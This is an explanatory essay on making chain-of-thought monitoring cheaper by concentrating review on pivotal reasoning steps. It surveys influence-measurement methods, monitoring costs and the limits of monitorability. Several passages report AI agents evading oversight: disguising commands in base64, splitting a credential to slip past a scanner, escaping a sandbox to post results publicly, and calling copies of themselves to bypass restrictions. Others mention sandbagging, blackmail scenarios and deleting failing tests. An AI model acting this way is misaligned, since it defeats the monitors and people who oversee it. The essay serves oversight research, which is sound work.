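# Can concentrating oversight on pivotal reasoning steps make chain-of-thought monitoring cheaper?

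## What chain-of-thought monitoring reads and what it costs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. The chain of thought may run from a few sentences to many pages, as the model restates the problem, tries an approach, spots a mistake and tries again. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding good final answers, and the models learn to write whatever helps produce those answers.

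Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), describes an automated system that reads the reasoning along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or examine the case more closely. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

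Reading a reasoning model's entire chain of thought costs money, and much of the text has little effect on the outcome. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on the few sentences that strongly affect the outcome and skim or skip the rest.

A trace is one complete chain of thought from one run of a model. A step is one sentence of a trace, unless a study defines it otherwise. A monitor is a model, classifier or person that reads a trace and judges whether it shows misbehaviour. The monitor's detection rate is the share of misbehaving traces it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of innocent traces it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that flags every trace has a perfect detection rate but also flags every innocent trace.

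### Why read the reasoning at all

A model's actions are often ambiguous. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that these answers are harmless in themselves and that the worry is the model's reason for giving them. The reasoning trace may state that reason plainly. Korbak and colleagues collect examples from earlier research in which models wrote "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a made-up example of a model that wants full control of a user's computer and writes "so I will lie and trick them into doing so".

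Training explains why a model would write such a thing down. Developers grade the final output, so a model learns to keep objectionable material out of it, but they mostly don't grade the chain of thought directly. The model is therefore under less pressure to make its reasoning look good.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much the reasoning helps a monitor. It describes 13 evaluations, across 24 environments, in which the monitor has to predict some property of a model's behaviour. Some change one thing in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, which human experts list in advance, and test whether the monitor can tell which route the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict outcomes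 that the experimenters can check independently, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI plots its results using G-mean², which is the detection rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and flags 10% of innocent cases scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

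Two of the findings suggest that monitoring with less compute will work less well, unless the compute is saved by skipping text that doesn't matter. First, models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor, so the traces most worth reading also take the most compute to read. Second, monitors improved with size and with the amount of reasoning they did before giving a verdict. When the monitored model was OpenAI's o4-mini, extra reasoning improved the monitor faster if it had access to the chain of thought.

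OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, for instance whether it had done anything "sketchy", and giving the monitor the new reasoning as well. This generally helped, especially where the model had reasoned little the first time. The method is closer to selective review because a developer can ask the extra questions only in cases that deserve a second look.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

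The architecture of nearly all frontier models gives a reason to expect their chains of thought to contain something worth reading. These models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and higher layers can use what lower layers computed for this token and earlier ones. Information can return from the top of the stack to the bottom only as a token the model writes, which enters at the bottom on the next pass.

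A calculation with more successive stages than the model's stack of layers can hold has to pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory. Most people can multiply two small numbers in their heads but need paper for two seven-digit ones, and the model uses its chain of thought in a similar way. They also make the empirical claim that models, because they learn from human writing, tend to reason in language that people can follow. If the worst things a model could do, such as secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, require long planning, then some of that planning should appear where a monitor can read it.

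The paper acknowledges that the argument has a limit, because reasoning short enough to fit within the model's layers need not appear in the text. Whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning remains an open question. Even on a hard task, the model may write out only the harmless part of its reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues have shown that this last possibility is real. They gave models difficult diagnosis problems and kept the cases where the model needed its chain of thought, meaning that without it the probability of the right answer was below 1%. Then they compared how often the model got the answer right with some attribute of the patient in the prompt, such as sex, and with that attribute missing. To take invented figures, if the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct answers must owe something to the attribute.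 In symbols, the lower bound is

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

where *p*₁ is the success rate with the attribute and *p*₀ the rate without it. On one medical task the bound came out at 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical attribute. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

The paper suggests how a chain of thought can be necessary and still leave out something that shaped the answer. A model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then be able to take the patient's age into account in a single pass without mentioning it. The experiments covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and used a benign stand-in for misbehaviour, so the percentages don't carry over to sabotage by a frontier agent. The paper's hypothesis is that monitoring becomes reliable once the behaviour in question itself needs many consecutive passes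 of dedicated reasoning. Even so, the result limits any scheme for choosing which steps to read, because no selection rule can find an influence that appears in none of the steps.

That ceiling may be falling. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. Kahn (2026) reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses a looped design, which lets a model reason more before it writes anything.

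### How OpenAI watches its own agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use, which are models that run commands and edit files on a computer by themselves. In 2026 the company reported that it monitored 99.9% of this internal traffic, and that the rest came mostly from bespoke or local setups. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI also ran several different monitors, including older models, over each trajectory (the whole record of an agent's run). This offers some protection if a model would hide misbehavior by a copy of itself.

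The monitors found that agents had disguised commands in base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance, to get past monitoring. Agents had also called copies of themselves to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and tried to slip instructions to their own users. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming. The monitors caught everything that employees had reported independently, and more. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many cases the employees and the monitors both missed.

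Practice changed in the summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods, which kept looking for ways around obstacles where earlier models had given up. In one evaluation, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post its results publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner never encountered the complete string.

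OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the entire trajectory as it unfolds and can stop a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

OpenAI found that a sequence of actions can look unacceptable even when each action looks acceptable. This is a problem for selective review, because someone who sees only a sample of the steps may see only acceptable ones. Selective review could still have caught the credential case, though, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing all this to get around the scanner. One such sentence is enough to reveal the evasion if it is among the steps the monitor reads.

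By late October the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, activation probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations), a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and a human response. If the cheap layers decide what reaches the expensive ones, as the order suggests, then OpenAI is already concentrating its oversight on selected cases. The proposal here would also select sentences within a case.

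### Where the money goes

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) reports the company's own figure for its new monitoring. If the figure means 20 units of monitoring compute for every 100 units of ordinary work, halving the monitoring compute would reduce the total from 120 to 110, a saving of about 8%. Removing monitoring entirely would save about 17%. Saving 8% of the compute for a large fleet of agents would still save a lot of money, but selective review won't transform the economics of running AI.

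The cost of monitoring has four parts, and skipping steps affects them very differently.

The obvious cost is the text that the monitor reads. It grows with the length of the trace, and much faster if the monitor rereads the whole trace each time the agent acts. If an agent performs 100 actions and produces 1,000 tokens with each, reading the trace once at the end covers 100,000 tokens, while rereading it after every action adds up to about five million. Providers can store text that a model has already processed and charge less for it the next time. Skipping steps also reduces this cost, but by less than the number of skipped steps suggests, because the monitor needs some of the surrounding text to understand a step such as "fine, the other way then".

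The monitor also writes its own reasoning before it reaches a verdict, and the more it writes, the smaller the share of the cost that skipping part of the trace can save. Providers usually charge several times as much for a token that a model writes as for one it reads. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is five to one and the trace is 10,000 tokens long. If the monitor writes 1,000 tokens, the review costs as much as reading 15,000 tokens, and skipping 80% of the trace saves 8,000 of those, or 53%. If the monitor writes 4,000 tokens, the review costs as much as reading 30,000, and the same skipping saves only 27%. OpenAI found that monitors that reason for longer are better monitors. Skipping would reduce the monitor's writing too only if a shorter text led to shorter reasoning.

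Delay matters when an action has to wait for the monitor's approval. A transformer can process a long text in parallel but has to generate its verdict one token at a time, so generation tends to account for much of the delay. Leaving steps out of what the monitor reads therefore shortens the delay only modestly, and could even lengthen it if someone first has to work out which steps to leave out.

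The last part is human time, which depends mostly on the false alarm rate. If 100 of a million traces involve misbehaviour, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand will send people 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 180 hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. Skipping steps doesn't by itself reduce this work. Skipping would help if the monitor judged each step separately, since each judgement is another chance of a false alarm, or if the human reviewers could also read only a few marked steps.

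So the saving falls mainly on the first part, the reading, and reaches the other three only indirectly.

### The proposal

A step's influence is how much it changes what comes after it, above all the final answer or action. A pivotal step has much more influence than most others in its trace. The proposal is to make each step's inspection probability, the chance that it gets reviewed, rise with its influence while keeping the expected cost within a budget. If step *i* costs *cᵢ* to review and has inspection probability *pᵢ*, the expected cost is the sum of *pᵢcᵢ* over the whole trace. In ordinary full monitoring, every *pᵢ* equals 1.

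In a trace of 100 steps, ten of them pivotal, a monitor might review all ten pivotal steps and each of the other 90 with probability 0.1, for an average of 19 steps. It would always review evidence contained in a single pivotal step, but would review evidence contained in a single ordinary step only 10% of the time. Spreading the same effort evenly would give every step a 19% chance of review, so concentrating on pivotal steps makes the monitor more likely to catch evidence there and less likely to catch it elsewhere.

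No published experiment appears to run this scheme from end to end, so the case for it depends on three conditions that researchers have studied separately or that can only be calculated.

Influence has to be concentrated. If it is spread thinly over hundreds of steps, there is nothing to concentrate review on.

Finding the pivotal steps also has to take little compute. Measuring influence usually means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point, which can easily use more compute than having a monitor read the whole trace.

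Concentrating oversight on pivotal steps also requires that misbehaviour show in those steps. A step's evidential value is how much a monitor can learn from reading it about whether the model is misbehaving, which is different from the step's influence on the answer. A model's choice of algorithm may settle the entire answer without giving the monitor any evidence about the model's intentions. The monitor would also need to read a passing remark that nobody checks the logs, even though the remark may have no effect on the answer.

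## How the influence of a reasoning step is measured

To measure a step's influence, researchers need to know what the model would have done without it. The trace doesn't show this, so they have to test it. They can cut the trace short and make the model answer, rerun the model from an earlier point, or hide a sentence from the model and see what changes later in the trace. These methods often identify different steps as pivotal, so the choice of method would affect which parts of a trace a monitor focused on pivotal steps reads.

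Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried several methods on the same traces. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, since no single sentence can make much difference on a problem that the model always solves, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Another language model sorted the sentences by function. About 33% carry out calculations, 20% recall facts, 16% state a plan, and 14% express doubt or backtrack.

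### A trace that changes course

One of the problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model multiplies five by four and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 in binary is 0110 and the zero at the front of the whole number doesn't count.

In sentence 12 the model writes that it should check, and in sentence 13 it suggests how, writing "maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". The conversion gives 419,430, which is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 bits. This conflicts with the model's earlier answer, so it redoes the arithmetic and eventually attributes the difference to leading zeros.

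Any of several sentences could be considered the pivotal one. Sentence 12 raises the doubt, sentence 13 changes the method, sentence 32 gives the decimal value, and sentence 41 is the first to state the right answer.

### Forced answers

The simplest method is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer. Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and repeated this 100 times at each point to measure how often the model gave each answer. A sentence scores highly if these frequencies differ a lot between the points just before and just after it. Researchers still use this method; *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cuts off traces on multiple-choice questions and has the model immediately choose from A to D.

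By this measure, calculations had the most influence. This is expected, because a model that must answer immediately can use only what it has already written and whatever it can work out in the few passes before the answer. Sentence 13 contains no new result, so a model forced to answer right after it is no better able to give 19 than it was one sentence earlier. Bogdan and colleagues report that forced answers miss the sentence's role entirely. The measure assigns the influence to the later arithmetic instead, even though the model was more or less bound to do that arithmetic once it had decided to convert the number.

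Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning is still a good way to find out when it has written enough to answer correctly, but is poorly suited to identifying what led it to reason that way.

### Counterfactual importance

The alternative is to sample rollouts, which are continuations of a trace from a chosen point to the end. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts that started just after it and 100 that started just before it. In the second group, the model wrote some other sentence in its place. They compared the final answers of the two groups. Because every rollout runs to the end, this measure includes the effect a plan has on the answer through the calculations it leads to.

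However, the replacement sentence often means the same thing as the original. The paper lists five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the right answer. One of those two proposes converting the number to decimal first, which is the same idea as sentence 13, so we can't learn from that rollout what happens when the model lacks the idea. The researchers therefore ran the sentences through an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept only the rollouts where the similarity between the replacement and the original was below 0.8, the median in their data.

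Write *Sᵢ* for the original sentence, *Tᵢ* for its replacement, *A* for the final answer when the original stays in place and *A*′ for the final answer when it doesn't. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

importance(*Sᵢ*) = *D*ₖₗ[ *p*(*A*′ | *Tᵢ* ≉ *Sᵢ*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ],

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the possible answers *a*,

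*D*ₖₗ(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln( *P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*) ).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that without a certain sentence the model answers "20 bits" in 80% of rollouts and "19 bits" in 20%, and that with the sentence the figures are 30% and 70%. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.785 − 0.251 ≈ 0.53.

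A sentence that only moves the model from 50–50 to 40–60 scores about 0.02, and one that moves it to 45–55 scores about 0.005. Halving a shift cuts its score to roughly a quarter, so influence looks more concentrated on this scale than it would in percentage points.

When the researchers averaged the scores by type of sentence, planning and uncertainty management scored higher than calculation and the recall of facts. Sentences that check earlier work scored fairly low, and sentences that announce the final answer scored lowest. Sentence 13 had the highest score in its trace. The model's chance of answering correctly had been falling from sentence 6 to sentence 12, and it jumped at sentence 13. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems. This is decent evidence for small models doing mathematics, but the researchers chose the ten problems for their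 uncertain outcomes, so the results are little evidence about a coding agent's trace.

Counterfactual importance has weaknesses too, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) identifies three. A sentence that leads the model away from the right answer can score as highly as one that leads it there, because KL divergence measures only how much the distribution of answers changes. The score also rises when probability shifts between wrong answers. For example, a sentence that leaves the right answer at 50% but changes the split between two wrong answers from 40–10 to 10–40 scores about 0.42, nearly as much as the sentence in the example above. Finally, when the context largely determines what comes next, few replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence, so the estimate is based on very few rollouts.

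Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and warn about cases with fewer than ten differing replacements. In a rough calculation with two equally likely answers, a sentence with no influence still gets a positive score because of chance differences between the two groups of rollouts. The score averages about 0.01 with 100 rollouts in each group, and about 0.06 if only nine remain after filtering in one of them, which is three times the score of a real shift from 50% to 60%. Some sentences will therefore look pivotal by chance. But calculation sentences are among those with the fewest differing replacements, so this error should raise their scores, and they still scored low. The finding about planning sentences is therefore probably not an artefact of the noise.

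### A measure with a direction

Du and colleagues prefer a simpler quantity, which they borrow from reinforcement learning, where it is called the advantage. It is the probability of some chosen outcome after the step minus the probability before it:

advantage = *P*(outcome | text up to and including the step) − *P*(outcome | text before the step).

They estimate both probabilities from 50 rollouts and treat each paragraph, rather than each sentence, as a step. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model first suspects that it made a mistake in setting up the problem, and later that the mistake is in the coordinates of one point. Although the two remarks read much alike, the first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the model's eventual answer from about 52% to about 94%.

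The advantage depends on which outcome is chosen. Du and colleagues discuss two options, a correct answer or whatever answer the model gave in the original trace, right or wrong. They mostly use the second because it shows what led the model to give that answer.

A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Suppose a strong model is evaluating a long logical expression and reaches the right answer wherever the researcher restarts it. Each intermediate result is part of the proof, and an error in one might make the final answer wrong. But the model would have written each one correctly anyway, so none of them changes the probability of a correct answer. Rollout measures only identify steps where the outcome was still uncertain, so they identify none in a trace whose outcome was certain throughout.

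Conversely, a sentence can correlate with an outcome but have almost no influence on it. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025), a model decided whether to invite job applicants to interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, yet its measured effect was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the decision. The sentence would still be useful evidence for a monitor because it states the decision outright.

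### Ideas that come back

Counterfactual importance measures the effect of removing an idea at only one point. If the model omits sentence 13 but proposes the decimal conversion three sentences later, many rollouts will end in the same answer as before, and the sentence will look unimportant even though the answer depended on the idea.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by measuring how hard an idea is to remove. They resample from the sentence's position and find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has come back, so they resample again from the matching sentence. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

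They then recompute importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance⁺⁺(*Sᵢ*) = *D*ₖₗ[ *p*(*A*′ | *Tⱼ* ≉ *Sᵢ* for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ].

This measure is called counterfactual++ importance. It differs from the earlier formula only in requiring every later sentence, not just the replacement, to differ in meaning from the original. In traces that ended in blackmail, ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, and planning sentences stood out only under the stricter version.

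The rollouts kept by the stricter measure are not a random sample. In the base-16 problem, the rollouts that never mention converting to decimal may be mostly those in which the model was confident in "20 bits" and stopped early. The score would then mix the effect of losing the idea with the effect of whatever made the model confident. The more resilient an idea is, the fewer rollouts remain without it, so the estimates are least certain for the ideas the method is meant to detect.

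It would be easier to write a different sentence into the trace by hand. Macar and colleagues tested such edits in scenarios where the model could threaten to expose someone's secrets. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or runs mostly changed the outcome very little, while sentences the model itself produced at that point changed it much more. The model often ignored the inserted text or soon overrode it. On mathematics problems the difference was less clear, and handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan more often than resampled ones did (65% against 55%). Still, the result is a reason for caution about any method that adds text the model would not have written.

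### Attention from receiver heads

The remaining methods in *Thought Anchors* use the model's internal computations. When a transformer generates a token, components called attention heads each assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information the head takes from each one. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 of these heads. If heads give a large weight to one sentence while the model generates many later sentences, that sentence may be influencing them.

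For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between tokens to measure how much attention each sentence gives to every earlier one. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from later sentences, excluding its nearest neighbours. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrate it on a handful of sentences. They identified these heads by their high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few extreme values dominate a distribution. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from the 16 most concentrated heads.

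Heads whose attention was concentrated on one half of the problems tended to have concentrated attention on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67. Switching off 512 receiver heads cut the model's accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads cut it to 37%. But 512 is more than a quarter of all the heads in the model, and with 256 switched off, accuracy hardly differed between the two groups (49% and 53%). Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but these results don't show that the sentences they attend to determine the answer.

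Sentences that plan or manage uncertainty again scored highly, as did those that check earlier work, although checks had shown little influence when measured with rollouts. The two results are compatible because later sentences may often refer back to a check even if the model would have reached the same answer without it.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Each token has a fixed total of attention, which is split among more earlier sentences as the trace grows, and this lowers the scores of late sentences. Attention also favours recent text, and a late sentence is followed only by nearby sentences, which raises its score. The researchers see no reason why the two effects should cancel. They found no sign that position had produced any of their results, but they corrected for it only by ignoring attention between sentences that are close together.

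*ATTNPO* (2026) gives some evidence in favour of attention scores. It reports that certain attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, focus on essential steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its final solution. Removing the 30% of steps with the highest scores made the model noticeably worse at solving the problems, while removing the lowest-scoring 30% made little difference. The scores are available only after the model has finished reasoning, because they are based on attention from the final solution.

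### Attention suppression

A large attention weight does not prove that a sentence had an effect. To test for one, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to the sentence in every head and layer, then ran the model over the rest of the original trace. They used KL divergence again to compare the model's predictions at each later token with and without the block, and averaged the results within each later sentence. This produced a table of each sentence's direct effect on every later sentence.

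For the base-16 trace, the table shows the structure of the model's self-correction. It links sentence 12, where the model decides to check, to sentence 43, where it contrasts "19 bits" with the earlier result, and to sentence 66, where it explains the discrepancy. It also links the decimal value in sentence 32 to the later decision to verify that value.

This method keeps the later text fixed instead of letting the model generate a new continuation, and measures only how much less predictable that text becomes when attention to the sentence is blocked. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use, so its predictions may change for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content.

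### How well the methods agree

Good agreement between the methods would help the proposal greatly, because a monitor could then use attention scores, which need no rollouts, to find the steps that rollouts would have picked. In an Alignment Forum post, Bogdan and Macar similarly suggest that the slower methods could supply the ground truth for faster ones, which might then speed up monitoring at scale.

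To compare the methods, the researchers needed a rollout measure that covers later sentences as well as the final answer. They took the probability that a given later sentence appears, in the same or similar words, when the earlier sentence is kept, and subtracted the probability that it appears when a different sentence replaces the earlier one. In a problem about how often the digits 4 and 8 occur in a book's page numbers, the remark that the difference seems quite large made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go back over its steps.

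The methods agreed weakly. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two methods put the sentences in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Receiver-head scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by rollouts. Attention suppression had a correlation of 0.20 with rollouts, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two attention methods had a correlation of 0.19 with each other.

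If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.22, about 18% of the sentences in the top tenth by one measure are also in the top tenth by the other, compared with 10% by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, a monitor that read the 14 with the highest attention scores would cover two or three of the 14 with the highest rollout scores.

Bogdan and colleagues call the receiver-head correlation weak to moderate, though it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. They consider the correlations between suppression and rollouts substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and the rollout scores are noisy. Noise would also weaken the receiver-head correlation, but correcting for it would not make attention scores an adequate substitute for rollouts. Even if half of the variation in the rollout scores were noise, the correction would raise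 the correlation only from 0.22 to about 0.31. All these figures concern effects on later sentences, so they don't show that attention scores can find the steps that change the final answer, as the proposal requires.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether suppression scores predict the dependencies between steps that appear in a trace's text, such as a calculation using an earlier fact or a step carrying out a plan. People annotated these dependencies in 31 traces, and language models then annotated 1,260 more. For two models, on mathematics and science questions, the scores predicted the dependencies better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the ones just before it.

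Lee and colleagues examined 30 of the highest-scoring links missing from their map and attributed only 23% of the omissions to errors in the map. In the remaining links, the two steps were connected only distantly in the text or not at all.

The suppression scores may still reflect what the model actually used, which can differ from what a sentence appears to rely on. But the distance between sentences seems to account for most of the match between scores and text, and may also account for part of the 0.20 agreement with rollouts. A monitor can learn that a sentence depends on the one before it without access to the model's internals.

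### Removing a step and keeping the rest

A newer method gives up on the question of where the model would have gone and asks only about the trace at hand. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call it AttriCoT. It divides the prompt and the model's output into units, usually sentences, and deletes them one at a time. After each deletion the model runs once over the remaining text without writing anything new, and the method records how probable the model finds each later unit. It then fits a linear equation for each unit *yₜ*:

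log *P*(*yₜ*) ≈ *γₜ* + Σ *βₛₜ* *Iₛ*.

Here *Iₛ* is 1 if the earlier unit *s* is present and 0 if it is missing, *γₜ* is a constant, and *βₛₜ* is the influence of unit *s* on unit *t*. The number of runs equals the number of units, plus one for the complete text.

To test AttriCoT, the researchers deleted the units it ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the later text fell. They ran the same test on rankings from prompted language models and from a method in *Thought Anchors* that is closely related to attention suppression and masks one sentence at a time. AttriCoT beat the masking method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, although the margins were small on logic puzzles. Both methods easily beat the language models. The test favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT's scores estimate the fall in the existing text's probability, which is what the test measures.

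AttriCoT has the same limitation as suppression for selecting pivotal steps. If it deletes sentence 13 from the base-16 trace, sentence 14 ("Let's try that approach") and the whole conversion to decimal remain, so the model will probably still assign "19 bits" a fairly high probability. Sentence 13 could easily get a low score for its effect on the answer, even though it changed the answer in the rollouts. AttriCoT is better suited to explaining why a particular sentence appears in a trace, such as a suspicious one that a monitor has already found.

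*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) uses another definition, in which a step is important if removing it stops the model from reaching the correct answer.

### Influence on what?

Even studies that both use rollouts can disagree about which kinds of steps matter. In *Thought Anchors*, calculations had little influence and announcements of the final answer had the least. Du and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and counted how often each kind of step changed the odds by more than ten percentage points. With the model's reasoning mode on, calculations and uncertainty management were among the steps that most often caused such changes in correct traces. In incorrect traces, announcements of the final answer caused them most often. The disagreement could come from differences in the model, the length of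 a step, the scoring or the outcome, or from *Thought Anchors* leaving out the part of each trace after the answer had settled.

For monitoring, the most important choice is which outcome to measure influence on. Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing program pass its tests and has a 95% chance of succeeding. Halfway through, it writes that it could just delete the tests that fail. If the outcome is "the tests pass", this sentence may leave the probability at 95%. If the outcome is "the agent cheats", the same sentence might raise the probability from 2% to 90%. A monitor that ranked steps by their influence on success would skip the sentence that was most important to check.

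Which steps in a trace are pivotal therefore depends on the measure of influence and the outcome being studied. A developer who wants to catch misbehaviour has to measure each step's influence on the misbehaviour itself. Macar and colleagues did this by having a language model judge whether each rollout ended in blackmail, but this approach requires the developer to specify in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

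## How few steps carry the answer and what it costs to find them

Most studies of concentration take the final answer as the outcome, because a computer can check it. They consistently find that a model could reach the same answer from a small part of what it writes. The proposal needs pivotal steps, but none of the steps in that small part is pivotal if the rest of the trace repeats what they contain, because changing any one of them then makes no difference to the answer.

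### The smallest set of steps that is enough

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the shortest selection of sentences that still lets a model solve a math problem correctly. They tested five open models (GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and three sizes of DeepSeek's distilled R1) on two problem sets, MATH-500 and the larger HARP.

A selection has to pass two tests. The first is sufficiency: shown only the selected steps and made to answer at once, the model must be right in at least four attempts out of five. The sentence "the answer is 12" would pass this easily, so the second test, attainability, asks whether the model could plausibly have written the selection. It uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how improbable a model finds a text:

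attainability = 1 − (PPL(selection) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace)).

A selection as natural as the full trace scores 1, and one as surprising as the bare answer scores 0. The threshold is 0.8. A core subsequence is a selection that passes both tests but would fail one of them if it lost any single step.

A trace of 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ possible selections of steps, so the researchers took a shortcut. They deleted every sentence that gives the answer away by itself, then kept only the shortest opening section of the trace that passed both tests. This left between 34% and 64% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. They then went through these steps from least to most influential, removing each one only if the rest still passed.

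They tried three ways of ordering the steps. One used gradients, which estimate how much the probability of a later step would change if the model's internal representation of an earlier one changed slightly. Another used a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, and the third was random. With gradients, the core was 18% to 31% of the shortened trace. The random order gave 22% to 33%, and on HARP with OLMo it gave a smaller core than gradients did (24% against 26%). Gemini's ranking always gave the largest core, at 31% to 43%.

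The random order performs well, so most of the result comes from the removal test, and knowing the influence scores in advance adds little. This makes the small size of the core more believable, since it doesn't depend on one way of scoring steps. It also makes the scores less promising as a replacement for the test.

The core is an even smaller share of the whole trace, about 6% to 19% if we multiply the averages. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HARP, the core is around 15 of 109 steps.

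These figures cover only 15% to 47% of the problems. The researchers dropped traces that were unfinished, wrong or unnecessary (the model could answer without reasoning), as well as those that no longer supported the answer after the sentences that gave it away were removed. The last filter alone cut the 14-billion-parameter model's HARP problems from 3,014 to 1,022.

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the core may be a more informative target for monitoring than the full trace. But one of their results counts against using the core to find pivotal steps. When they deleted, paraphrased or blanked out a single step and left the rest of the trace unchanged, the model still nearly always got the answer, which they attribute to redundancy. So a step can belong to the core and have almost no influence if another sentence in the trace does the same job.

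### The point where the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found something closer to a pivotal step. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model answer at each cut, and recorded its confidence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS-20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest in the same trace.

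The boundary often comes early. Across mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The models often kept hedging and checking their work after that, but this had little effect on the answer.

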